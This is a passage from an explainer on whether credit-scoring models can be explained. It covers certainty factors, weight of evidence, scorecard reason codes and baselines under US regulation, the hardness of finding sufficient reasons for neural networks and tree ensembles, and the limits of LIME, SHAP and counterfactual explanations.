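Chaining rules causes another error. A lender could reasonably write the rule "bank error, so missed payment" with a factor of 1, since a bank error always makes the payment fail. Multiplying by 0.9, the factor of the next rule, from missed payment to distress, gives 0.9 for distress. A confirmed bank error would then raise the probability of distress from 10 to 53 per cent, when it should not change it at all.

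Adding a rule that counts a bank error as evidence against distress, with a factor of -0.9, cancels the mistake. But the new rule is false on its own, because bank errors are just as common among customers in distress as among the rest. If someone later deleted the missed-payment rule, the system would treat a bank error as a sign of financial health and put the chance of distress at about 1 per cent. This repair gives up the attraction of certainty factors, which was that people could edit one rule without worrying about the others.

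Another limitation appears when there are three or more possible explanations. Heckerman and Horvitz imagine three jars of jelly beans, one with a white and a black bean, one with two white beans and one with two black. You pick a jar at random and draw beans without looking inside, putting each one back. If the first bean is black, the chance that you have the mixed jar doesn't change. If you have already drawn a white bean, a black one proves that you have the mixed jar. The rule "black bean, so mixed jar" would therefore need a factor of 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, but a rule can have only one factor.

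These criticisms seem decisive as theory, and the method's inventors largely accepted them. Buchanan and Shortliffe wrote that many of MYCIN's rules were not independent in the required way, as Heckerman and Horvitz acknowledge in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*. Shortliffe later reviewed the method's limitations with Heckerman. Their review, *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, recommends the belief network, another name for the Bayesian network.

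For the missed payment, such a network has one arrow to the payment from distress and another from bank error. The payment's table has four rows, one for each combination of the two causes. Three copied credit reports would all depend on the single bank record, so the program would not count them as separate evidence. Somebody has to supply more probabilities than a few rules would need, though Heckerman and Horvitz argue that expressing the same knowledge as rules usually takes at least as much work.

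A network also has a weaker kind of locality. Once we know that the customer missed the payment, a credit agency's report of it no longer depends on whether the cause was distress or a bank error. An expert can therefore check the network one table at a time. The final probability is harder to check this way because it combines the tables with everything observed so far, and a new fact in one part of the network can change what an old fact in another part contributes.

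### When reasons add up

There is a situation in which every fact does have a fixed effect, and a large part of the lending industry relies on it. It is easiest to see with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. A 10 per cent chance of distress means odds of 1 to 9. New evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, so a missed payment changes them from 1/9 to 10/9, which is 53 per cent again. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

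$$\log \frac{P(h \mid e)}{P(\text{not } h \mid e)} = \log \frac{P(h)}{P(\text{not } h)} + \log \frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e \mid \text{not } h)}.$$

Here $h$ is the hypothesis, such as distress, and $e$ is the evidence. The last term is the weight of evidence. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) traces the idea to Charles Peirce in 1878 and credits the statistician I. J. Good with making it popular.

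In natural logarithms, the customer's odds of distress start at -2.20, and the missed payment adds 2.30. If the loan applications are independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, they add 0.69, and the total of about 0.80 converts to a 69 per cent chance of distress. The amount each fact adds does not depend on the other fact or on which comes first. The lender can therefore give these amounts as reasons and say that the missed payment counted for more than three times as much as the applications.

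When facts aren't independent, their weights still add up, but each weight depends on the facts already counted. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) gives the general formula. In the bank error example, if the lender counts the missed payment first, the missed payment adds 2.30 and the bank error then subtracts 2.30. If the lender counts the bank error first, it adds nothing, because bank errors are equally common among customers with and without distress. The missed payment then adds nothing either, because the bank error already guaranteed it. The total is zero both times, but the first order gives two strong, opposing reasons and the second gives none, and the probabilities give no basis for choosing between them. Averaging over the possible orders, which is the idea behind a popular form of feature attribution called Shapley values, gives plus 1.15 for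 the missed payment and minus 1.15 for the bank error, which matches neither order.

A scorecard removes this ambiguity by giving every fact a fixed number of points. The lender divides each characteristic into bands, such as under 24 months of credit history, and compares how common each band was among past defaulters and among everyone else. If 30 per cent of defaulters had short histories and 10 per cent of the others did, the ratio is 3 and its natural logarithm, the weight of evidence, is 1.10. Logistic regression then fits a coefficient for each characteristic, which is multiplied by the weight of evidence to give the characteristic's contribution to the score. Lenders usually rescale the result so that more points mean less risk.

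The coefficients can reduce double counting between correlated characteristics, but they cannot adapt a band's weight to one person's circumstances. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, give the example of an applicant using 85 per cent of the available credit. That figure has the same weight of evidence in a fifteen-year file with no late payments as in a two-year file with recent late payments, though a credit officer might well see the two cases differently.

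Scorecard points always add up because their designers make them do so, but the contributions of separate pieces of evidence may not. Sudjianto and Burakov show that the sum of these contributions can be too low or too high. If a file contains two copies of the same late payment, neither copy adds information once the other is known, so their separate contributions are zero even though the late payment matters. If two facts are informative only as a pair, removing either one destroys all the information, so each seems to deserve full credit and the contributions sum to twice the true total.

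Ten per cent of customers in distress have had a bank error and so have 10 per cent of the rest, so its weight of evidence is zero and a developer using the usual method would probably leave it out. A customer whose bank had admitted the mistake would then lose as many points for the missed payment as a customer who had run out of money. The developer can fix this by scoring only missed payments that were not the bank's fault, but somebody has to think of doing that first, as they would with an exception to a rule.

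### Compared with whom?

With those reservations, a scorecard gives the lender an exact record of the points for each characteristic, their sum and the pass mark. But this record doesn't establish which characteristics were the reasons for a refusal.

An applicant might score 10 for debt, 15 for credit history and 20 for past payments, a total of 45 when the pass mark is 60. Debt is the lowest score, but that means little if nobody gets more than 12 for debt. To find out where the applicant lost points, the lender needs to compare each score with a baseline, such as the average for applicants who just passed or the average for all applicants.

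| | Debt | History | Payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This applicant | 10 | 15 | 20 | 45 |
| Average of those who just passed | 20 | 20 | 22 | 62 |
| Shortfall | 10 | 5 | 2 | 17 |
| Average of all applicants | 22 | 32 | 30 | 84 |
| Shortfall | 12 | 17 | 10 | 39 |

The main reason for the decision is debt if the applicant is compared with those who just passed, but credit history if the applicant is compared with all applicants. The applicant, the scorecard and the decision are the same in both comparisons, and the arithmetic is correct in both.

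The choice of comparison group could affect what the applicant does next. An applicant who is given debt as the reason may start paying off a credit card, while one who is given history may conclude that they can only wait. The comparison with people who just passed seems more useful for reapplying, because it stays close to the pass mark. Matching their average on debt and history would bring this applicant to exactly 60. But this comparison can hide a weakness that those people share. They average only 20 for history, 12 points below applicants as a whole, so a short history hardly stands out among them.

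US lenders must give the main reasons for refusing credit. In a 1982 interpretation, the Federal Reserve, which then wrote the rules, accepted more than one baseline for choosing those reasons. *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on Regulation B, contains the present wording and does not require any one method. A lender may pick the factors on which the applicant's score "fell furthest below the average score" of applicants "at or slightly above the minimum passing score", or make the same comparison with the average for all applicants. The lender may calculate the averages while developing the system or while using it. The commentary also accepts "any other method that produces results substantially similar to either of these methods".

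A 2026 rule changed other parts of Regulation B but not these provisions, according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026).

Under this wording, the lender could put either debt or history first. A third method need only resemble one of the two, so it could agree with the first and contradict the second. The CFPB requires the reasons to relate to factors the system actually scored, and requires the lender to include every factor that was a principal reason. These requirements exclude invented reasons, but they don't determine which baseline to use, because the choice of baseline determines which reasons count as principal.

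The choice of baseline matters less when a scorecard has only three characteristics, because the lender can list them all. The CFPB's commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. On a scorecard with a dozen characteristics, the baseline may therefore determine whether the applicant is told about a problem at all. The notice is unlikely to reveal this, because the commentary doesn't require the lender to state the baseline or explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender may write "length of residence" even where "too short a period of residence" would be clearer.

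A refusal under a fixed rule avoids the problem. A lender that automatically rejects anyone who has declared bankruptcy must name the bankruptcy as the reason, and doesn't need to compare the applicant with others. Many lenders combine a score with rules or human judgement. They must take their reasons from the score if the applicant fails at the scoring stage, or from what a credit officer reviewed if the officer refuses an applicant who passed it.

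Scorecard software makes the dependence on a baseline explicit. DMG's *PMML 4.3*, an open format for exchanging statistical models, requires a baseline score whenever a scorecard produces reason codes, the short labels that lenders turn into sentences. The developer may use the highest, lowest or average score for each characteristic, a risk-neutral score or something else. If the highest scores on the card above were 30 for debt, 35 for history and 50 for payments, the shortfalls would be 20, 20 and 30. Payments would then come first, though neither of the CFPB's two methods would put it there. Debt and history would tie for second place, and the format breaks ties in favour of the characteristic listed first in the file.

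Grouping can matter as much as the baseline, because the format adds together the shortfalls of characteristics that share a reason code. Suppose the lender gave history and payments the single code "credit record". Compared with those who just passed, debt would still rank first, with a shortfall of 10 points against 7. If the lender also split debt into card balances and other loans, short by 6 and 4 points and each with its own code, "credit record" would rank first. To reproduce the reasons a year later, an auditor would need the baseline scores and the list of codes as well as the points. A note that the baseline was "the mean" is not enough, since *BaselineMethod*, a page of software documentation for the format, describes that label as purely informational, and the program uses only the baseline numbers.

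The CFPB's two methods assume that each factor has its own score, which is not true of a tree ensemble. Researchers therefore choose a reference applicant and divide the difference between the applicant's total score and the reference's among the characteristics. In a worked example, *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) uses the 75th percentile of every input as the reference. The age of the applicant's credit accounts for almost 60 per cent of the difference, and recent credit inquiries for about 31 per cent. Setting each input separately is convenient, but the resulting reference may not resemble any real borrower.

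Sudjianto and Burakov use actual passing applicants instead, and find that the choice among them can matter too. One simulated applicant had a recent serious late payment and was using 53 per cent of their available revolving credit, such as credit cards. The researchers first compared this applicant with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, and the late payment was the biggest reason for the low score. They then used passing applicants whose payment records were more similar. These people were using 27 per cent of their revolving credit on average, and the applicant's higher use became the biggest reason.

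## Why can a neural network or a large tree ensemble not simply be read?

A scorecard is readable because it lists a fixed number of points for each fact. A bank can print every fitted number in its neural network, or every question in its tree ensemble and the value at the end of each branch, but neither printout contains such a list.

### A network with two inputs

Suppose a lender uses a network with two inputs: $D$, the applicant's monthly debt payments in tenths of income, and $H$, the length of the credit history in years. Between the inputs and the output are two hidden units, which produce the numbers $a$ and $b$. With invented weights, the whole network is

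$$a = \max(0,\ D - H - 1), \qquad b = \max(0,\ D + H - 5), \qquad \text{risk score} = 2a - b.$$

Each unit adds and subtracts its inputs and outputs zero if the result is negative, a common design known as ReLU. The lender refuses anyone with a risk score above 2. For the applicant with payments of 45 per cent of income and an 18-month history, $a$ is 2, $b$ is 1 and the score is 3, so the lender refuses.

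Here is what happens if debt payments rise by a tenth of income:

| Credit history | Score at 45% of income | Score at 55% of income | Effect of the extra debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 8.5 | +1.5 |
| 18 months | 3 | 4 | +1 |
| 6 years | -5.5 | -6.5 | -1 |

The network has no single number for how much debt counts. More debt makes the applicant look riskier, but makes somebody with six years of history look safer. The lender could guess at a reason, perhaps that other lenders trust people with long histories and large debts, but nothing in the printout can confirm it, because training only adjusted the weights to reduce error. Both units also mix debt and history, so neither unit represents just one of them.

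With patience, a person can still read this network. Each hidden unit is either active or at zero, which gives four combinations, and each has a simple formula:

| Active units | Risk score |
|---|---|
| Both | $D - 3H + 3$ |
| Only $a$ | $2D - 2H - 2$ |
| Only $b$ | $5 - D - H$ |
| Neither | 0 |

Each formula is as easy to follow as a scorecard. The first formula applies to the applicant now. If the applicant still has payments of 45 per cent when the history reaches four years, the third will apply and extra debt will start to lower the score.

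Each additional hidden unit can double the number of on/off combinations. A network with 24 hidden units can have 16.8 million combinations, and one with 300 can have more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Many combinations never occur, and each applicant falls under only one formula. But that formula is reliable only until some unit switches on or off, so it may be wrong about the effects of changes the applicant would like to make. Another training run can also produce a network with different formulas that predicts just as well.

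### A hundred trees

A single decision tree is easy to follow because each applicant takes one path through it. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (Takemura, Otani and Inoue, 2026) describes an experiment, discussed below, that used ensembles of 100 trees with up to six questions on each path. One applicant's trace through such a model can contain up to 600 answers and 100 results.

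That would fit on a few pages, but it would be hard to learn anything from them. Credit history might appear in forty of the trees. One might test whether it is longer than 17 months and another whether it is longer than 23, each after different tests of debt or income. A computer can rerun the model in an instant to find out how six more months of credit history would affect the decision, but to find out which facts determined the refusal, it has to consider every way the other facts could have been different.

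### Which facts settle the decision?

Researchers define a sufficient reason as a smallest set of facts that fixes the decision whatever the other inputs are. For the lender with two rules, the sufficient reason for the refusal was the 45 per cent debt burden together with the 18-month history, and nothing else on the file could have reversed the refusal.

The "smallest" set of facts that justifies a refusal can mean a set from which no fact can be removed, or the set with the fewest facts. Suppose the lender also rejects anyone who has declared bankruptcy, and the applicant has done so. The bankruptcy is enough for a refusal, and so are the debt burden and short history together, though neither of those two is enough alone. Most researchers would count both sets as sufficient reasons because nothing can be removed from either, even though the bankruptcy set is smaller.

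Checking whether a set of facts settles a scorecard's decision takes one sum. The scorecard applicant in the previous section had 10 points for debt, 15 for history and 20 for payments, against a pass mark of 60. The highest possible scores were 30, 35 and 50. To find out whether debt and history settled the refusal, the lender assumes the best possible score for payments. The total is 10 + 15 + 50 = 75, which is a pass, so those two scores did not settle it. The same test gives 65 for each of the other two pairs, also a pass. The sufficient reason is therefore all three scores together, which tells the applicant very little.

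This check is quick because the best score for payments is the same whatever the applicant's debt and history. In the two-input network, the best level of debt depends on the history. With many inputs that interact in this way, the obvious method is to try every case.

Thirty yes-or-no inputs allow $2^{30}$ cases, about 1.07 billion. To check whether five particular facts settle a decision, the lender has to try every combination of the other 25, about 34 million. At a million cases a second, that takes 34 seconds. Checking every possible set of five facts would take 55 days. With 60 inputs, checking just one set of five would take more than 1,100 years.

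A better way to choose which sets to check is to start with all the facts fixed and let one vary. If the decision can't change, the program leaves that fact free. Otherwise, it fixes the fact again. It then repeats the test with the next fact. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) explains that this needs only about as many checks as there are inputs. The facts still fixed at the end form a set that can't be trimmed, but a shorter set may exist, and testing the facts in a different order can produce a different set.

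The program also has to free the facts one at a time. In the previous section's example of the duplicated late payment, either copy can vary without changing the decision as long as the other stays fixed, but freeing both at once could reverse it.

### Hard in the worst case

That leaves the cost of each check. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared how this cost grows for decision trees, linear models (which include scorecards) and neural networks. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, later completed the comparison for tree ensembles, which turn out to be in the same position as networks:

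| Question | One decision tree | Linear model | Neural network or tree ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these facts settle the decision? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| What is the shortest sufficient reason? | Hard | Fast | Harder still |
| What is the fewest inputs whose change would reverse the decision? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| What share of the remaining cases would the model approve? | Fast | Hard | Hard |

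"Fast" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means that every known method takes exponentially long on some models. Most computer scientists believe that no better method exists, but this depends on the unproved conjecture that P ≠ NP. The problem marked "harder still" would probably remain hard even if we could instantly solve the hard problems in the first and third rows.

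Checking sufficient reasons is hard for neural networks because their units can act as logic gates. A unit can compute NOT with $\max(0, 1 - x)$, which turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. A unit can compute AND by adding up $n$ yes-or-no inputs and subtracting $n - 1$, so that it outputs 1 only if every input is 1. With enough of these units, a network can represent any logical puzzle, so a fast way to check sufficient reasons in every network would also solve all such puzzles quickly.

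In tree ensembles, the difficulty comes from combining the trees. Bassan and colleagues show that the problems stay hard even when every tree is tiny, but that most of them become manageable when the number of trees is small and fixed. Three trees with 64 endpoints each have at most 262,144 combinations of endpoints, few enough for a computer to go through them all. A hundred such trees have about $10^{180}$. Bassan and colleagues therefore suggest using a few deep trees rather than many shallow ones if explanations matter. Combining linear models does not avoid the difficulty, because the problems are hard even with just two models that vote.

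According to *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025), even getting reasonably close to the length of a network's shortest sufficient reason is hard in the worst case. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) reports similar results for sets of facts that make the decision very likely but not certain.

These results concern the worst case as models grow, and a particular bank's model may be much easier to analyze. For example, counting cases (the bottom row of the table) is hard for a linear model if its weights can be enormous, but Barceló and colleagues show that it is fast if the weights are whole numbers of ordinary size, as scorecard points usually are.

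The theory also measures how much work a computer must do, not whether a person can understand the model. A computer could quickly check a sufficient reason in a decision tree with a million branches, even though nobody would ever read the tree. Finding the shortest sufficient reason is hard even for a single tree, the model people most often call interpretable. Barceló and colleagues don't claim to have found the right definition of interpretability, and they acknowledge that a worst-case analysis may not reflect how hard models are to explain in practice.

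### What solvers can handle

In practice, programs called solvers do much better than trying every case, because they can rule out large groups of cases at once. In a tree ensemble, for example, a solver can treat two incomes as the same case if they fall on the same side of every threshold.

Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, tested solvers on 3,755 predictions from 21 public datasets with 7 to 60 inputs. Their tree ensembles had 50 trees for each possible outcome, each at most three or four questions deep. On a laptop, the solver found a sufficient reason in every case, typically in about a quarter of a second. Takemura and colleagues used deeper trees and a limit of 100 seconds. Some of their ensembles were random forests, in which the trees vote. For these, an existing solver found a sufficient reason every time, while their own method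 succeeded 58 per cent of the time.

These results seem to put many credit models within reach, as long as they have a few dozen inputs and about a hundred fairly shallow trees. A lender whose model has a thousand deep trees would have to run its own test.

The sufficient reasons are long, though. The typical one contained eight inputs in Ignatiev and colleagues' tree ensembles and 15 in their neural networks, while the CFPB sees little benefit to an applicant in more than four reasons. They are long partly because the guarantee covers every combination of the other inputs, including impossible ones such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of credit history. Researchers can set the solver to ignore impossible applicants, but somebody has to specify which combinations are impossible.

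A single decision may also have many sufficient reasons. In *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, Ji and Darwiche (2026) listed all the sufficient reasons for individual decisions on 19 datasets, using forests of 9 to 100 shallow trees. The average number per decision ranged from 1 to 761, depending on the dataset. All of these reasons would be accurate, so a firm could choose which to give, as it can with counterfactual explanations.

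Reversing a decision usually takes far fewer facts than guaranteeing it. Ji and Darwiche found that changing fewer than two inputs, on average, reversed the decision, and in Ignatiev and colleagues' tests one was typically enough. Ignatiev and colleagues also compute which other facts must stay the same for the change to work. A lender could use this to tell an applicant that cutting debt payments to 1,600 will lead to approval if income and existing loans stay the same, whatever else in the file changes. That would protect the applicant from the second refusal described earlier.

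Listing every alternative is hard for solvers. In Ignatiev and colleagues' test, listing all the smallest changes that would reverse a decision took more than five minutes in 428 of the 3,755 cases, and one of the completed lists had 17,697 entries. In Takemura and colleagues' test, the existing solver succeeded in only 43 per cent of cases when it had to list every minimal set of conditions whose change could reverse the decision. A lender can therefore often prove that an explanation is correct without being able to list the alternatives it leaves out.

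Neural networks are a bigger obstacle. Solvers handled all the networks in Ignatiev and colleagues' experiment, typically in less than a tenth of a second, but these had only 24 hidden units and at most 1,121 fitted numbers. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) tested networks with one to four hidden layers of 50 units on small images of handwritten digits, and used a smaller network in one experiment to reduce the number of runs that hit the time limit.

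Larger networks require a weaker guarantee. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, explained the decisions of a small network that recognises traffic signs. A method based on an exact solver took about three minutes per image and returned 338 inputs on average, while their own approximate method took seven seconds and returned 322. Both sets of inputs fix the decision only if the other inputs change very slightly. For a loan, this is like promising that a refusal would stand if the applicant's income were 1 per cent higher, with no promise about 10 per cent. The researchers say that exact solvers do not scale to large networks.

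### Research on the insides of networks

Another approach, called mechanistic interpretability, is to work out what the parts of a network do. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, researchers change a model's internal values directly to establish cause and effect, whereas feature attribution is meant only to show which inputs mattered.

Suppose a researcher suspects that unit $a$ in the two-input network detects debts that are large for the length of the credit history. Setting $a$ to zero lowers the applicant's score from 3 to -1, which changes the refusal to an approval. Setting $b$ to zero raises the score to 4, and the refusal stands. The refusal therefore depends on $a$, but the researcher would still need to check when the unit is active across many applicants to find out whether the description of $a$ is correct. The survey likewise treats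 causal relevance as one of several tests, along with validity, faithfulness and robustness.

In large networks, one unit often responds to several unrelated things, so no single description fits it. Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the units' outputs as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They hope each feature will have a meaning people can name.

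Most of the prominent work is on language models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that it can now describe in plain language some of what happens inside them. In one study it trained Claude to translate its internal numbers into text. In another it found information that the model held internally but did not include in its output. Such a translation is itself a model's output, so it needs the same tests as any other explanation.

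These findings concern particular mechanisms, and an account of one mechanism can pass every test yet cover only a small share of what the model does. Before relying on such an account, a lender would need to know the share of refused applicants whose scores it correctly predicts. The laboratories are also cautious about their newest results. In *Circuits Updates* (2026), Anthropic's interpretability team asks readers to treat its June findings like preliminary experiments that a colleague mentions at a lab meeting. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda says his team now judges its work by whether it helps with testable tasks on current models. This is a sensible standard, but the tasks concern AI safety, and success at them would not show that the methods can explain a refused loan.

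In finance, *Beyond the Black Box* (2025) applies mechanistic interpretability to language models for credit risk analysis and bias detection. Language models process text, but the networks and tree ensembles in this section turn a table of facts about an applicant into a score. A lender that uses one of these would still have to do the interpretability work on its own model.

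## How far can explanations computed after the fact be trusted?

A lender that cannot interpret its neural network or tree ensemble can still test how the model responds to different inputs. For example, staff can change an applicant's income, run the model again and see what happens to the score. Many after-the-fact explanations come from large numbers of such runs, and they are short enough to put in a letter. But they also depend on choices made outside the model, such as which changes to try, so an explanation can be misleading even when the calculation is correct.

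### Three methods on one small model

Suppose a model declines anyone whose debts are too high or who has no guarantor. Only one of the four possible kinds of applicant gets a loan:

| Debts | Guarantor | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | Decline |
| High | No | Decline |
| Low | No | Decline |
| Low | Yes | Approve |

The model declines an applicant who has high debts and a guarantor. High debts alone are a sufficient reason, because they lead to a refusal with or without a guarantor. People can see this by reading the model, which makes it a good test for explanation methods normally used on models they can't read.

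LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) uses a simple formula to approximate how the opaque model treats applicants similar to the one whose decision is being explained, unlike surrogates that approximate the whole model. The software creates many variations of the applicant's data and runs each through the model. It then fits a linear formula to the results and presents the formula's weights as the explanation.

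Let $D = 1$ stand for high debts, $G = 1$ for a guarantor and an output of 1 for a refusal. If all four combinations are equally common among the variations, the best fit is

$$g = 0.75 + 0.5D - 0.5G.$$

The formula gives the guarantor as much weight as the debts, and it gives the applicant 0.75 where the model gives 1. If the software instead used variations closer to the applicant's case, leaving each fact unchanged 90 per cent of the time, the guarantor's weight would be +0.9, the debts' weight would be -0.1, and the formula would give 0.99.

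Freiesleben and colleagues measure the fit by the average squared gap between formula and model across the variations. The gap is 0.0625 for the first formula and 0.0081 for the second. A small gap is evidence of a good fit only for applicants as similar as the variations were, and somebody has to decide how similar the variations should be.

Shapley values come from game theory, where Shapley proposed them in the 1950s. The best-known software for estimating them is SHAP. The calculation starts from the model's average output, which is 0.75 here because three of the four combinations lead to a refusal. It then adds the applicant's facts one at a time, averaging over the facts it hasn't yet added, and notes how far each one moves the average. It does this for every possible order:

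| Order | Effect of debts | Effect of guarantor |
|---|---|---|
| Debts first | 0.75 to 1: +0.25 | 1 to 1: 0 |
| Guarantor first | 0.5 to 1: +0.5 | 0.75 to 0.5: -0.25 |
| Average | +0.375 | -0.125 |

The two shares add up to 0.25, the difference between the applicant's output of 1 and the average of 0.75. The general formula for the share of fact $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

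Here $F$ is the set of all facts, $S$ is any group of them that leaves out $i$, and $|S|$ is the number of facts in the group. The term $v(S)$ is the average output when the facts in $S$ keep the applicant's values and the rest vary. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the facts in $S$ come before $i$. The number of groups doubles with every extra fact, so the software usually estimates the result from a sample.

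Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017. The software searches for the most similar application that would get the opposite decision, and reports the difference. In this case it would report that the model would have approved the application if the applicant's debts had been low, without mentioning the guarantor. Huang and Grote consider the method attractive because it takes little computation, works with any kind of model and doesn't require anyone to examine the model's inner workings.

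But which case is "most similar" depends on how distance is measured. The applicant refused earlier under the short-history rule would have had a different result with any one of three changes: payments 200 lower, an income 500 higher or a history six months longer. If the software compares raw numbers, the six-month change is the smallest, and the advice is to wait. If it compares percentages, the payments change by 11 per cent, the income by 12.5 and the history by 33, so the advice is to pay off debt. Freiesleben and colleagues add that most software searches by trial and error and accepts a close case, which may not be the closest.

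### Should the guarantor get a share?

The guarantor had no effect on the refusal, yet its Shapley value is -0.125. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) take results like this as proof that Shapley values are unsuitable for explaining decisions. They call an input irrelevant if it belongs to no sufficient reason, and they think an irrelevant input should get a value of zero. They had already made this case in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), which also describes the reverse error, where a relevant input gets a value of zero.

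To find out how common the problem is, they checked every possible model that gives a yes-or-no answer from four yes-or-no inputs. There are 65,534 such models, excluding the two that always give the same answer, and each has 16 possible applicants. In 99.67 per cent of the models, an irrelevant input got a share for at least one applicant. In 61.72 per cent, an irrelevant input got a bigger share than a relevant one, and in 1.9 per cent it got the biggest share. One of the worst cases was a small decision tree in which the only irrelevant input got 0.17, while the three inputs that fixed the decision each got 0.12 in the other direction.

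These percentages count a model as affected if the problem occurs for even one of its 16 applicants. Across individual applicants, an irrelevant input got some share in 75 per cent of cases, outranked a relevant one in 10 per cent, and came first in less than 0.2 per cent. Nearly all small models of this kind therefore give an irrelevant input some share for at least one applicant, but they rarely rank one first.

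*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) continues the argument with two decision trees published by others, one for diagnosing an illness and the other for judging whether fruit is ripe. An irrelevant input outranked a relevant one in 19.7 per cent of all possible cases for the first tree and 16.8 per cent for the second. For five models built from public datasets, the figure ranged from 11.5 to 33.3 per cent. The calculations treat every combination of inputs as equally likely, but some combinations are more common than others among loan applicants, so the rates for a real lender could be higher or lower.

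A defender of Shapley values can answer that the guarantor's share is justified because, for somebody who doesn't yet know about the debts, learning of the guarantor makes a refusal less likely. Half of applicants with a guarantor are refused, compared with three-quarters of all applicants. The value of -0.125 is the average of that effect and the zero effect the guarantor has once the debts are known. *Null importance* (2026) describes a similar pattern for predictive accuracy, where an input that adds nothing to the full model can still earn a share because it is informative in smaller combinations. On this view, people use the two methods to answer different questions. A sufficient reason identifies what settled the decision, while Shapley values divide up the difference between this applicant's result and the average.

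This seems right as a defence of the mathematics, but it is a much less convincing reason to copy the largest shares into a refusal letter, because the applicant wants to know what settled the decision. It would help if the lender listed only facts that pushed towards refusal, which would remove the guarantor. But Marques-Silva and Huang found that even among inputs that pushed in the same direction, an irrelevant one outranked a relevant one in about 1 per cent of their cases, down from 10 per cent without the restriction.

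### Getting two answers to one question

A firm that uses several of these methods will eventually get conflicting reasons for the same decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists from US technology and financial companies who used such tools at work. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One recalled a loan refusal in which two methods differed on whether a bankruptcy had contributed to the denial or weighed against it.

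All but one of the 25 thought it pointless to compare the numbers themselves, because a LIME weight and a Shapley value measure different things. They looked instead at which facts ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction. The researchers turned these comparisons into measures of agreement and applied them to six explanation methods across four datasets and eight models. The methods often disagreed.

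They then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as going with a favourite method, or did not know what to do. The researchers chose only conflicting pairs, so the result does not show how often a bank would face this problem. It suggests, though, that few banks have a sound procedure for resolving it.

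Choosing one preferred method does not solve the problem, because methods can disagree even when each is calculated correctly. In the guarantor model, LIME with a wide neighbourhood gives debts and the guarantor equal weight, Shapley values give debts three times the guarantor's weight, and the counterfactual leaves the guarantor out.

Two runs of the same tool can also give different results. In principle, there is only one set of Shapley values for a given model, applicant and rule for averaging. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) traces the variation in practice to three sources: SHAP samples the groups of facts, it fills in missing facts with values from a sample of other records, and developers retrain the model. A lender can remove the variation due to sampling by saving and reusing the random settings and the sample of records, but this doesn't make the results more accurate.

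Retraining a model can change the explanations of its decisions even when its predictions are just as good. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. For example, if the number of credit cards people hold is strongly correlated with their total card limit, one training run may produce a model that relies on the number of cards, and the next an equally accurate model that relies on the limit. A ranking that is faithful to each model will change between the two. A ranking that stays the same will be wrong about one of them, and a ranking that leaves the two inputs unordered is incomplete. If a lender retrains its model between March and April, a borrower refused in both months could therefore get different main reasons even though nothing in their file had changed.

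### Would paying off debt help?

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that even if debts had a large share in a refusal, it doesn't follow that paying some off would help. An applicant who learns of that share will probably conclude that it would.

Their theorem covers methods with two properties, which they call completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the shares add up to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its average output for the baseline. Linearity means that if the model adds up a separate effect for each input, each share depends only on that input's own effect. SHAP and integrated gradients, a popular method for neural networks, have both properties.

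The difficulty is clearest when debt payments are the only input. Suppose the model gives an applicant with payments at 45 per cent of income a risk of 0.6, and the average over past applicants is 0.4. Completeness then requires a share of 0.2. The share is the same whether risk rises or falls as payments increase past 45 per cent, as long as the average is still 0.4, so the applicant cannot learn from it whether borrowing less would lower the risk. In the two-input network of the previous section, extra debt did lower the risk score of people with long credit histories.

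The same thing happens with more inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near the applicant and any number, some model behaves that way and gives the input that number as its share, provided the model is free enough to change shape elsewhere. Suppose a rule uses the shares to separate models where paying off debt helps from models where it hurts. Its worst-case chance of being right about the first kind and its worst-case chance for the second add up to at most 1, a total that tossing a coin also achieves.

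This result describes the worst case, and for a scorecard the shares do give the correct direction. The paper therefore also looks at averages. For one family of very simple curves, the sign of the share gave the wrong direction in between a quarter and a half of the models.

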